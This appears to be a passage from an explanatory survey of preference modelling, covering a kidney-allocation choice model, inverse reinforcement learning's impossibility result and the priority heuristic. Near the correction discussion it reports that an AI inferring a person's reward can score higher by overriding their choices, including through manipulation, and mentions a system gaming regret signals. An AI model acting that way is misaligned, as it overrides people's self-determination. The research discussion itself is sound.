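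Logistic regression appears when the editing rules are as simple as possible. Assume that σ⁻¹(H(x, y)) is a weighted sum of the differences between the options. Every editing rule then reduces to multiplication by a weight, hᵢ(xᵢ) = wᵢxᵢ, and if σ is the logistic curve, the model is

H(x, y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)))

This is also the Bradley–Terry model with weighted adding as its score. If σ is the cumulative normal curve instead, the result is probit regression. A weaker assumption is that improving an attribute never makes a patient less likely to be chosen, which allows editing rules to have steps and bends as long as they never reverse direction. Another theorem in the paper concerns choices among three or more options. If adding an option never changes the ratio of the chances of choosing two others, σ can be logistic.

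All of these axioms concern only the probabilities of choices, not the order in which a person considers attributes or any other step in deciding, so people who decide in quite different ways can satisfy them equally well. Cousins and colleagues present the axioms as describing an ideal process, meaning how people would decide without internal or external constraints. They accept that real choices sometimes violate transitivity and depend on the order of presentation.

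Some of the rules from the interviews also violate the axioms. For example, a person might ignore any difference in waiting time of two years or less. If three patients are identical except that they have waited one, three and five years, this person is indifferent between the first two and between the last two, but favours the patient who has waited five years over the one who has waited one. In the formula, two gaps of zero add up to zero, so the model must predict indifference between the first and last patients too. No editing rule can avoid this, because the model edits each patient's waiting time separately, while the person ignores a difference between patients. Seven interviewees described pruning by the size of a difference.

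Codomain span also can't hold exactly in the researchers' kidney data. In one of their two studies, patients had four attributes with three possible values each, which allows only 81 different patients. Comparisons among them can't produce every probability between 0 and 1. The theorem gives a reason to try this kind of model, but evidence that it suits people's choices has to come from the data.

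### Fifty-five people and five simulations

The choices came from an earlier project, in which participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients a day for ten days. Study One had 15 participants and described patients by dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and past crimes. Study Two had 40 participants and used elderly dependents, life gained, waiting time, working hours and obesity. After removing repeated pairs and sessions with failed attention checks, Cousins and colleagues had about 383 choices per person in Study One and 330 in Study Two.

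They fitted a separate model to each person, training on 70% of the choices and testing on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times. They allowed at most one attribute in the context and selected it using a held-back part of the training data. They tried both cross-entropy loss and hinge loss, which penalises predictions that are wrong or correct by too small a margin.

They also wrote five simulated deciders, DM1 to DM5, based on rules that people described in the interviews, and generated 1,000 choices from each. The table gives average accuracy on choices held out of training.

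| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, cross-entropy loss | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Two-stage, hinge loss | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Elastic net (logistic regression that penalises large weights) | 89% | 88% | 85% |
| Support vector machine | 89% | 89% | 85% |
| Drift-diffusion | 89% | 88% | not run |
| Bradley–Terry with a neural-network score | 90% | 78% | 77% |
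| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Generalised additive model (a curve for each attribute) | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85% | 82% | 79% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The 78% in the row labelled Bradley–Terry is evidence against the neural network that scored the patients, not against the Bradley–Terry formula, because the logistic regression uses the same formula, with a weighted sum as the score, and does well in Study Two.

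The two-stage model predicts real people's choices about as accurately as logistic regression. Its best result in Study Two is one percentage point higher, or about one more correct prediction per person out of roughly 99 test choices. The appendix describes the two models' accuracy as comparable for every participant. These results are useful evidence against the objection that a model built from human rules must predict worse, but weak evidence that people use those rules, because logistic regression does nearly as well without thresholds or interactions. This is unsurprising given Dawes's work on crude linear models, since each attribute in these studies pushes the choice in a consistent direction.

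The two-stage model beat logistic regression more clearly on the simulated deciders, 89% to 85%. It also reached high accuracy with fewer training choices, especially on the simulations. That could matter for a system that has to learn one person's preferences from a few dozen answers. But the researchers built thresholds and diminishing returns into the simulated deciders, so the lead shows how much the method gains if people decide that way.

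### One participant and one simulation

The model's other advantage is that people can read it, which Cousins and colleagues illustrate with participant P4 from Study One. In P4's fitted editing rules, dependents and alcohol have the most influence, and past crimes have almost none. Life gained matters only for patients without dependents. The first dependent counts for much more than the second, which the researchers interpret as an approximate threshold.

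Logistic regression found which attributes mattered most to P4, but it couldn't find the interaction or the threshold because it has only one weight for each attribute. A decision tree found the interaction and the threshold for dependents, but it was right on 70% of P4's held-out choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression. The two-stage model was right on 78%, give or take 5 points. All three figures are well below the averages for Study One, so P4 was harder to predict than most participants.

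P4's editing rules fit more than one process. Patients in Study One had zero, one or two dependents, so the rule for dependents is only three numbers. A large step followed by a small one could come from a threshold applied with some inconsistency, or from a person who gives each further dependent less weight. The interaction is also ambiguous. P4 might consider all four attributes and discount life gained for patients with dependents, or might check dependents first and look at life gained only when there are none. Both methods would produce the same choices, but in a Mouselab table the second would leave some boxes closed.

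The researchers know the true process behind the simulated decider DM1 because they wrote it. DM1 gives a patient one point for gaining more years of life than the other patient, one for having any dependents, and one for having waited more than six years. It then adds random noise to the difference in points and picks the patient the result favors.

Suppose patient A would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited seven years, while patient B would gain 10 years, has two dependents and has waited three. A gets two points and B gets one. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so DM1 picks A 84% of the time. When the points are equal, DM1 picks at random. Even someone who knew the rule would often predict wrongly, so the two-stage model's 76% accuracy on DM1 is better than it looks. Logistic regression reached 74% and a decision tree 68%.

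The fitted editing rules correctly jump between zero and one dependent and at about six years of waiting. But DM1 gives the point for life gained to the patient who would gain more years, regardless of the size of the difference. If three otherwise identical patients would gain 10, 20 and 30 years, DM1 picks the patient with more years 84% of the time in every pair. A two-stage model with a logistic curve that got the two neighbouring pairs right would have to predict about 97% for the patients with 10 and 30 years, because the differences in score add up.

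DM5 decides entirely by tallying, or counting how many attributes favour each patient. It is the only simulated decider for which Cousins and colleagues don't report that their model was more accurate than logistic regression and a neural network. Their paper lists tallying as a possible aggregation rule, but the version they tested averages the edited values. Averaging gives the same choices as tallying if each attribute has only two edited values, but can give different choices if it has more.

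### The comparison with people's own accounts

The two-stage model learned from choices alone. The data for real participants included response times, but only the drift-diffusion model used them. Neither the paper nor its appendix compares a participant's fitted editing rules with that participant's own explanation, and the interviews were a separate study. Cousins and colleagues say user studies are still needed to find out whether people understand and trust the fitted models.

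The paper therefore shows that a readable model with room for the rules people describe can predict choices as well as standard models, and can recover some of those rules from a simulated decider that uses them. It does not test whether P4 follows the rules in P4's fitted model. The results support the claim that the model predicts people's choices and, less firmly, that it captures their trade-offs, but they do not establish that it reaches those choices the way any real person does.

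A fairly easy test would be to ask participants to describe their rules before seeing the model, then check whether each description matches that person's fitted rules better than someone else's. A match would still depend on people knowing how they decide, and Morris and colleagues found that some participants knew this much better than others.

### Trust, justification and decisions with no right answer

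A model that reasons as people do could be worth having even if it predicted no better than other models. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some people, organisations and governments may be willing to hand high-stakes decisions only to an AI system that reasons as they would. They claim that developers should be able to build such a system for those who want it, not that it is always best. Many of the same people worked on the interviews and the two-stage model, so the three works are not independent support for the view.

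The team surveyed 150 people in the US about three imaginary systems. One couldn't explain its decisions. Another explained them accurately, but its reasoning could feel foreign. The third explained them accurately and reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". Participants were told that all three were equally accurate, and 87% could imagine situations in which they would prefer the third. A statistically significant majority preferred it for five of 16 uses, including medical allocation, bail, military targeting and advice on moral dilemmas. People tended to prefer the system with foreign reasoning for fixing software and flagging card fraud, and the unexplained system for predicting the weather and scheduling meetings.

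The wording favours the third system, since few people would turn down a thoughtful, informed adviser. Many participants also asked only for an explanation in their written answers, which the foreign reasoner would provide too. A later question better separates the wish for similar reasoning from the wish for an explanation. Participants ranked systems for allocating kidneys and for deciding whom a self-driving car should protect in an unavoidable crash. All the systems matched the participant's own considered decisions equally often. Participants usually ranked first a system that reasoned as they would want to, was easy to understand and could be modified. The same system without the option to modify it came second, ahead of one that reasoned differently but was just as easy to understand and could be modified.

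This is reasonable evidence that people value similar reasoning for its own sake, or expect it to hold up better in cases they haven't seen, though it is a stated preference about imaginary products. The same survey also suggests that people care more about other qualities than similarity when the stakes rise. Participants rated how much various qualities would increase their trust, on a scale from 0 to 5. Moving from low to high stakes raised the rating for deciding as the participant would by 0.37 points, compared with 0.80 for giving a clear explanation and 0.76 for correcting the participant's own errors and biases.

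Studies of professionals offer similar evidence. Keswani and colleagues cite one in which dermatologists trusted a diagnostic system more when its explanations overlapped with their own. In another, military medics would delegate decisions to colleagues who accepted somewhat more or less personal risk than they did, but medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured patients from their own group. This suggests that a model may not need to weigh every factor as a person does, as long as it excludes reasons the person finds unacceptable. Measuring held-out accuracy could fail to reveal that a model uses such a reason if the reason rarely changes the choice.

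The argument from justification starts from the fact that nobody can look up the right answer to a moral question. No later event reveals, for example, which of two patients should have received a kidney. A developer can check whether a model agrees with someone's past choices, but those choices may have been careless or inconsistent. Cousins and colleagues argue that in such cases the user has to be able to understand and evaluate how the model decides. They add that people expect an AI system to justify its moral decisions as a human would.

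This is a good argument for a readable model, but a readable model need not reflect how anyone thinks. A hospital could inspect the weights in a logistic regression, find that alcohol counts too heavily and change them, even if nobody on its staff decides by adding weights. It could also tell a patient truthfully how the model reached its decision. Fidelity helps when the explanation is supposed to be the user's own, as when a doctor has to defend a decision that software made in the doctor's name. A two-stage model that reproduces the doctor's choices but not the reasoning behind them could then do harm, because its neat editing rules might persuade the doctor and the patient that the doctor had reasons the doctor never had.

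Users therefore need some evidence that the model's reasons match people's. Keswani and colleagues suggest comparing evidence from people's own reports, hidden-information boards like Mouselab, eye tracking, thinking aloud, and new choices that vary the attributes people say they rely on. Each method has its own errors, so agreement between them would be more convincing than any one alone.

Such tests mostly record how people decide now, whereas Keswani and colleagues want a system that reasons as its user would "given sufficient time and information". A tired doctor might look only at a patient's age and regret it afterwards. A model that considered everything the doctor thinks relevant would fail a test that compared it with the doctor's eye movements, but the doctor might still choose that model.

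## The view that choices and thoughts cannot by themselves reveal values

An eye tracker could show that the tired doctor looked only at a patient's age, but not whether that was a mistake. Another doctor might look only at age because, after long thought, nothing else seemed relevant. The eye tracker would record the same thing for both doctors, and both would choose the same patients.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved a general result of this kind about behaviour. The paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which software infers people's reward functions from what they do. Most such methods assume that people choose the best option, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what the software could infer without any assumptions about how rational people are.

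### One choice, five explanations

A person can be modelled as two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R scores every action in every situation from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

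Suppose someone always chooses flat A over flat B. Flat A has the better rent, but flat B has the higher weighted total, 67 to 53. Dividing the totals by 100 puts them on the right scale. At least five pairs fit this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | What an AI system maximising the reward would pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: compares only the most heavily weighted attribute | 0.53 | 0.67 | B |
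| Reversed shortcut: turns every wish into its opposite, then applies the shortcut | −0.53 | −0.67 | A |
| Indifferent: takes A whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy: takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | A |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | B |

With the indifferent planner, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. The greedy planner uses a made-up reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, so the person counts as perfectly rational. With the anti-greedy planner, the person is perfectly irrational and always does what they least want.

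The reversed shortcut builds such a pair from any sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. The two minus signs cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. In the example, the person under this explanation wants high rent, a long commute, cramped rooms and noise, but fails to get them. An AI system acting on this explanation and choosing from all four flats in the earlier table would pick D, which has the lowest weighted total.

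Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

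The Bradley–Terry model has the same ambiguity. The earlier scores of 2.0 and 0.8 gave a 77% chance of picking the first reply when β was 1, and scores of −2.0 and −0.8 give the same chance when β is −1. No number of picks can show whether β is positive or negative, so developers get sensible scores by assuming that it is positive, meaning that people tend to pick what they think is better.

Armstrong and Mindermann also borrow a result about how much an AI system can lose when it doesn't know a person's reward function. Suppose one flat is worth 1 to the person and the other −1, and the system can't tell which is which. Picking either flat outright may lose 2 compared with the better choice. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller expected loss. In general, whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half the maximum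 possible loss.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related limit for archives of passive observations. If two possible worlds would produce the same archive but call for different actions, any procedure that relies only on the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. This is because its chances of recommending the two actions add up to at most one, so they can't both be above a half. The paper adds that reliable statements of preference, interventions, or justified limits on which worlds are possible can overcome this limit.

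### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. This length depends on the programming language, so they limit their claims to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

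Applying the planner p to the reward R in any compatible pair generates the behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A program that generates the behaviour needs only a few more lines to become one of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, the extra lines make the planner ignore the reward and run the program. For the greedy planner, they assign a reward of 1 to any action that matches the program's output. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Reversing a sensible pair adds only two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity hardly helps distinguish a person who wants comfort from one who wants misery.

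Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair has to specify how strongly each bias affects each choice. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational. Nobody has found a simple procedure for sorting behaviour into values and errors, despite a very long search.

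These arguments show that a sensible pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the behaviour. The shortest program that generates someone's behaviour might contain their real values and habits of thought. The degenerate pairs would then have to include that program, making them slightly longer than the sensible pair. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, saw little novelty in the basic impossibility theorem but was convinced that human biases are complex even for someone who knows the behaviour. The result about reversed pairs is more secure, because it doesn't depend on a guess about how complicated people are.

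Other filters also fail. Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the indifferent planner, because it runs about as fast as the behaviour it reproduces. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures in which a person acts by rote in some situations and follows a made-up reward in others.

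### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Inferring people's values also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and people can't derive them from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. If a friend reaches for a cup of tea and knocks it over, most people conclude that the friend wanted the tea and not a wet table. People often agree about such cases, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions.

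The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt that people generally dislike pain. It matters more when there are two sensible explanations, as with the person who always takes flat A. They may care only about rent, or they may care about all four attributes and take a shortcut.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the result as a weakness of learning from demonstrations, which it contrasts with interactive feedback. But marking one reply as better is also behaviour, so the theorem applies equally to it. Comparisons have an advantage only because they rely on a more plausible assumption. A driver who brakes late probably didn't mean to, whereas someone asked to pick the better reply is probably trying to do so.

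### Looking inside the decision

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show how evidence about thinking could help. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could hold except four tens. Bob has been playing confidently. If Alice calls, she may want to win the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him. The reward functions for these two goals are exact opposites in this hand.

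Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. The Alice who wants money estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The Alice who wants Bob estimates it from his behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both call, but anyone who can read the program can tell which Alice is playing. As they point out, this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and nothing in a brain is labelled.

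An eye tracker could also separate these two Alices, because one would study the cards and the other would study Bob. But it would misclassify a third Alice, who wants the money and studies Bob because she thinks he is bluffing. To infer what she wants from where she looks, a researcher has to assume something about how her looking serves her goals.

Whether the theorem applies to process data depends partly on what counts as behaviour. Opening a box in Mouselab is an action. If the policy includes such actions, the theorem applies unchanged, since a planner that ignores the reward could open the four rent boxes and then take flat A. But if a planner is a claim about the steps inside a person's head, records of those steps are extra evidence, and they can rule out a planner that gets every choice right but the steps wrong.

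Suppose the log shows that someone opened only the rent boxes. That is evidence that they did not weigh all four attributes of these flats. But it fits a person who cares only about rent, a person who cares about all four attributes but is saving effort, and a person who wrongly believes that all the flats are equally quiet. A complete recording of the brain might reveal the belief about quiet, but a researcher would still have to decide whether saving effort is something the person values or a fault in how they pursue what they value.

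The same problem arises when one person offers more for the chocolate because it tastes better and another because they have just seen a high number. A recording could trace both causes in detail, but classifying the taste as a preference and the number as a bias requires a judgment about what people have reason to care about.

### Armstrong's search for suitable assumptions

Armstrong then looked for assumptions that would make the problem solvable. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong distinguishes two reasons for treating someone as having preferences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is meant to predict what they will do. Armstrong instead wants to find out what would satisfy them, which good predictions don't necessarily reveal.

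One of Armstrong's proposals is to look for preferences in the mental models people use when they compare things. *Partial preferences and models* divides the features of the world into a foreground, which the person is thinking about, and a background, which they are not. Given two settings of the foreground, y⁺ and y⁻, the person has a partial preference for y⁺ if they judge y⁺ combined with z to be better than y⁻ combined with z for every background z in a given range.

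Someone deciding whether to run or walk home may consider how tired they are and who is watching. Sweden's GDP and the position of Voyager 2 don't matter unless they leave their usual range, for example because Voyager 2 is about to hit the person. Similarly, someone might compare flats on rent alone because they expect noise to stay within normal limits. Their shortcut wasn't meant to cover a flat above a nightclub.

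One reader constructed a case in which every outcome on one side was better than every outcome on the other, but the geometry of the background meant that no preference could be identified under the definition. Armstrong replied that the definition was already obsolete. Its replacement was a preorder, a ranking that can leave some pairs of options unranked. Armstrong considered this more general but less like the way people think. Another reader asked about preferences that refer to other people's preferences, such as wanting someone's love. It isn't clear whether that person's behaviour, words or feelings would have to match the preference.

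Partial preferences were meant to be inputs to a larger project, in which an AI system would combine them into a single utility function. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, people would supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of combination, and the AI system would do most of the inferring.

In *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, Charlie Steiner objected that much of the difficulty may be hidden in the step of extracting a preference together with the mental model behind it. A system trained only to predict people could end up describing them in much more detailed terms than they use themselves, which matters in new situations. For example, someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to have artificial organs, but a system that had learned to preserve their present organs would refuse the replacements.

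A commenter answered that this was the ordinary problem of generalising from limited data. The system could list every reasonable interpretation of a person's values, construct cases where they conflict, and ask the person about those cases. Steiner doubted that people's answers about very unfamiliar futures would be consistent enough to rely on. The commenter's method works well for finding out whether someone cares about quiet, because people know what a noisy flat is like. Steiner's doubt is stronger when nobody has experienced the options.

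Armstrong also suggested using regret. Suppose a person receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone. If expressions of regret are honest, the person prefers the sword. They might still be an irrational person who wanted the sword, meant to lie about it and failed. Watching whether they try to get the sword would help exclude this. One reader replied that the example needs further assumptions about the reward function for the algebra to work.

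Armstrong himself had a more serious reservation, that people don't always mean what they say about a present, especially to the relative who gave it to them. Assuming that regret is honest in some contexts requires describing those contexts, which brings back much of the original problem. A system that trusted regret too much might also learn to prevent regret instead of giving people what they want.

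### Copying a shortcut or correcting it

This matters in practice when the person who always chooses by rent asks an AI system to find them a flat. The system could copy the shortcut and choose A, or correct for it and choose B. Cousins and colleagues raise the same question about their kidney model. Its axioms exclude some of the inconsistencies in real choices, so using it may align an AI system with an idealised version of how a person decides rather than the actual process. They think there are virtues to aligning with either one.

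A person's ideal process can mean the one they would follow without constraints, or the one that matches their judgments about what should be done. The two can differ, since a doctor with unlimited time might still want to favour a patient who reminded them of their mother, while believing that nobody should.

A shortcut may be worth copying because it can work better than the careful method. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) objects to treating heuristics only as sources of bias, because under uncertainty people can sometimes do better by using less information. The expected squared error of a prediction is its squared bias plus its variance plus unavoidable random error. Leaving out the random error, a crude estimate with a bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.01 has an error of 0.10, while an unbiased estimate with a variance of 0.2 has an error of 0.20. Someone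 who has lived in only two flats may be so unsure how much noise will bother them that they would choose better by ignoring it.

This is a good argument for simple rules when evidence is scarce, but a weaker one for copying a particular person's rule, because an AI system may have better evidence than that person. If the system has reliable data on how noise affects similar people, the reason for ignoring noise may no longer apply.

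A shortcut can also express a person's values. One participant interviewed by Keswani and colleagues considered only whether someone had dependents, not how many, and did so for a moral reason. A system that treated this as an error and counted each child would replace the participant's view with somebody else's.

The case for correcting people's decisions rather than copying them starts from the fact that people often decide badly by their own standards. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes using AI to help people avoid moral errors caused by ignorance, confusion and bias, with kidney allocation as the test case. A model that copied a tired doctor's shortcut would repeat the effects of tiredness in every later decision, even when nobody is tired.

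*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes a more systematic basis for correction, called resource rationality. It treats many apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time, attention and memory. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning when they are in a hurry. On this view, an AI system should infer what people would choose if they were more thoughtful and better informed, and give more weight to decisions they made after longer deliberation.

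Suppose the effort of checking the commute is equivalent to 0.05 on the reward scale for the flat-hunter, who expects the information to improve their choice by only 0.03. They will sensibly skip the check, even though they care about the commute. An AI system that can check the commute with almost no effort should take it into account. Under resource rationality, the system should therefore keep the person's values but not a shortcut they took only to save effort.

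The paper suggests that this assumption may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It excludes the anti-greedy planner, since a person who uses limited resources well isn't trying to fail. But it is itself a normative assumption, and it doesn't identify values without some independent evidence of how much effort a decision takes. If the flat-hunter ignores the commute, they may care little about it or find it hard to check, and a researcher who can assume any amount of effort can explain any neglect. An experiment could help by showing the flat-hunter the commute. If their choices then change, effort was probably part of the reason they ignored it; if not, indifference becomes more likely. Guessing the bias instead, and guessing wrongly, would distort the inferred values.

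Another danger of correction is that it can reward an AI system for taking over a person's decisions. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that has correctly inferred the reward of an imperfectly rational person can always score higher by doing so. Their definition of "overriding" a person covers both manipulative advertising and leaving someone to make their own mistakes. They acknowledge that their formalism does not yet account for self-determination. A person might reasonably want an assistant that points out flat B but still lets them take flat A.

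### When there is no answer yet

Both copying and correcting assume that the person has a preference for the AI system to serve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people often construct preferences from their reasons and values when they face a choice. It models a decision in three stages. People first evaluate the options separately by each value that matters to them, such as freedom or security. Then they try to make the values comparable, though some options may remain unranked. Finally, they act on whatever ranking they have. The paper's example of a hard case is a choice between a democracy where one would risk severe poverty and a rich country without political freedom.

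Forced choices conceal gaps in people's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who collect preference data often make participants choose between options they can't compare. The paper suggests that participants may respond by weighting their competing values, with weights that can vary. For example, someone might compare two flats on rent and commute alone, with flat A scoring 9 and 3 and flat B scoring 7 and 9. They will choose A whenever they give rent more than 0.75 of the total weight. If they do that 60% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model would give A a score about 0.41 higher than B's, exactly as it would for someone who has a slight, settled preference for A but sometimes chooses B by mistake.

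The difference matters if the person can still make up their mind. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that people can recognise when options are neither equal nor ranked, and can often form a preference by deliberating, even without new information. It claims that current AI agents fail to recognise such cases and would find it hard to form a preference this way. Before the person deliberates, there is no hidden preference for a correcting system to recover, and copying their first pick would fix the answer too early.

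In such cases the AI system could show the person what their shortcut leaves out and ask again. If they see the commute times and switch to flat B, the system would have been right to correct the shortcut, and if they keep flat A, it would have been right to copy it. But the question can also influence the answer. Asking about noise suggests that noise ought to matter, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which participants sometimes changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one side. Treating the later answer as better is another normative assumption. It is easy to accept when someone is choosing their own flat, but it needs more defence when a doctor is choosing between two patients, because neither has agreed to be judged by the doctor's later answer.

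## What people look up when choosing between gambles

Someone has to establish that a person took a shortcut before deciding whether an AI system should copy or correct it. Psychologists have often looked for evidence of shortcuts in choices between gambles, which offer payoffs with stated probabilities. Researchers can set the payoffs and probabilities exactly, and theories differ on which of these people need in order to choose. The clearest case is the dispute over a rule from *The Priority Heuristic* (Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2006), which predicts how people choose as well as what they choose.

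### Three attributes in a fixed order

The heuristic starts once a person has read about both gambles. If each gamble has two possible payoffs and neither can lose money, the person then goes through up to three steps:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble whose minimum is less likely.
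3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

The priority rule is the order of the attributes, and the stopping rule is the two thresholds. The decision rule is to take the gamble that is better on the attribute where the person stopped. Brandstätter and colleagues round the first threshold to the nearest number in the series 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on, because people tend to think about amounts in these steps.

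The heuristic's rivals are expectation models, which are compensatory. They give each gamble the value

V = Σ w(p) v(x)

where x is a payoff, p is its probability, and v and w turn them into a subjective value and a decision weight. If v and w leave the numbers unchanged, V is the gamble's expected value. Expected utility theory changes only the payoffs, while prospect theory changes the probabilities too.

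The heuristic accounts for some choices that expected utility theory can't. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer 100 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people also prefer a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because removing an 89% chance of 100 million from both options in the first pair produces the second pair. Someone using the heuristic would take the certain 100 million in the first pair because the minimum gains differ by more than the threshold of 50 million. In the second pair, both minimum gains are zero and their probabilities are close (90% and 89%), so the same person would choose the option with the larger maximum gain, 500 million.

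Thresholds can also lead to circular preferences. In data from the psychologist Amos Tversky, people usually chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles in a series of five, starting with a 29% chance of $5.00 over a 33% chance of $4.75. But they usually chose the last gamble, a 46% chance of $4.00, over the first, the 29% chance of $5.00. No model that gives each gamble a fixed score, including the Bradley–Terry model, can reproduce this pattern.

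### The same choice from different look-ups

Suppose gamble A pays 60 or 20 and gamble B pays 70 or 5, all at even odds. The expected values are 40 for A and 37.5 for B, so someone who calculates them picks A. Someone using the priority heuristic also picks A, because its minimum gain is 15 higher than B's, which exceeds the heuristic's threshold of 5 (a tenth of the largest gain, 70, rounded from 7). The choice therefore can't show which method someone used, but the information they looked up might.

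In Mouselab, this pair would fill eight boxes, one for each payoff and each probability. *Postscript* (Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2008) derives predictions by assuming that people first open every box once, finishing one gamble before starting the other. That takes seven moves from box to box. Four are between a payoff and its probability, two are other moves within a gamble, and one crosses to the second gamble. In the choice phase, someone using the heuristic reopens the boxes with 20 and 5, which adds one move. Someone calculating expected values reopens all eight boxes, which adds seven.

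In *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013) used the same assumptions to predict how often people open each box.

| Prediction for the pair, both phases together | Priority heuristic | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Total look-ups | 10 | 16 |
| Share of look-ups on minimum gains | 40% | 25% |
| Share on each of the other three attributes | 20% | 25% |
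| Moves between a payoff and its probability | 50% | 57% |
| Other moves within a gamble | 25% | 29% |
| Moves between gambles on the same attribute | 25% | 14% |

The predicted moves are fairly similar because the first reading accounts for seven of the heuristic's eight moves. The derivation also needs the slightly odd assumption that the person remembers the 70, which sets the threshold, but has to look up the 20 and the 5 again.

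### Predicting what most people choose

Brandstätter and colleagues first tested the heuristic on choices. Across 260 problems from four earlier studies, it predicted the majority's choice 87% of the time. Cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory, was right 77% of the time, and two other modified versions of expected utility theory were right 79% and 69% of the time.

This was a strong result for a rule with no adjustable parameters, but the comparison put rival models at a disadvantage. To avoid fitting noise, the researchers gave each rival parameters that others had estimated from different problems. On one set of 14 problems, cumulative prospect theory's accuracy ranged from 50% to 71% depending on which of these parameters they used. When they fitted the parameters to the same problems, its accuracy was 87% to 99% on the three sets where they tried this. Majority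 choices are also easier to predict than individual choices. Pachur and colleagues cite a later study in which cumulative prospect theory predicted individual choices better than the heuristic did.

Brandstätter and colleagues also found where the heuristic fails. Most people chose a 74% chance of 88 over an 86% chance of 19. Someone using the heuristic would choose the smaller prize, because both gambles have a minimum gain of zero and the chance of getting nothing is 12 percentage points lower with the smaller prize. In other problems, the expectation models predicted choices better than the heuristic once one gamble's expected value was more than about twice the other's. The researchers therefore limit the heuristic to difficult choices, where the expected values are close.

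The heuristic and cumulative prospect theory would have been hard to tell apart from choices alone, because with one set of parameters the theory made the same prediction as the heuristic on 89% of the problems to which both applied. Brandstätter and colleagues also ran one test of how people reach their choices, with 121 students. For gambles with two payoffs, the median choice took 9.3 seconds when the heuristic needed one attribute and 10.1 seconds when it needed three. The heuristic predicts a difference in this direction, but problems that need three attributes have similar minimum gains and similar probabilities, which could slow people down whatever rule they use.

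### Twenty-eight tests and a disputed ratio

*Process Models Deserve Process Data* (Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen, 2008) compared the heuristic's predictions with records of what people looked up. Of the 28 tests, 11 supported the predictions, three were significant in the opposite direction, and 14 were not significant. The heuristic accounted for some of the variation in attention to payoffs. It failed mainly because people moved between payoffs and their probabilities much more often than it implied, as they would if they were combining the two.

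In their reply, Brandstätter and colleagues stressed that only three tests had gone against them, though they agreed that the one about payoffs and probabilities mattered more than the others. Counting tests is a poor way to judge the heuristic. The 14 non-significant results could mean either that it was wrong or that the tests were too weak to detect what it predicted. A test of one model also can't show that another would do better.

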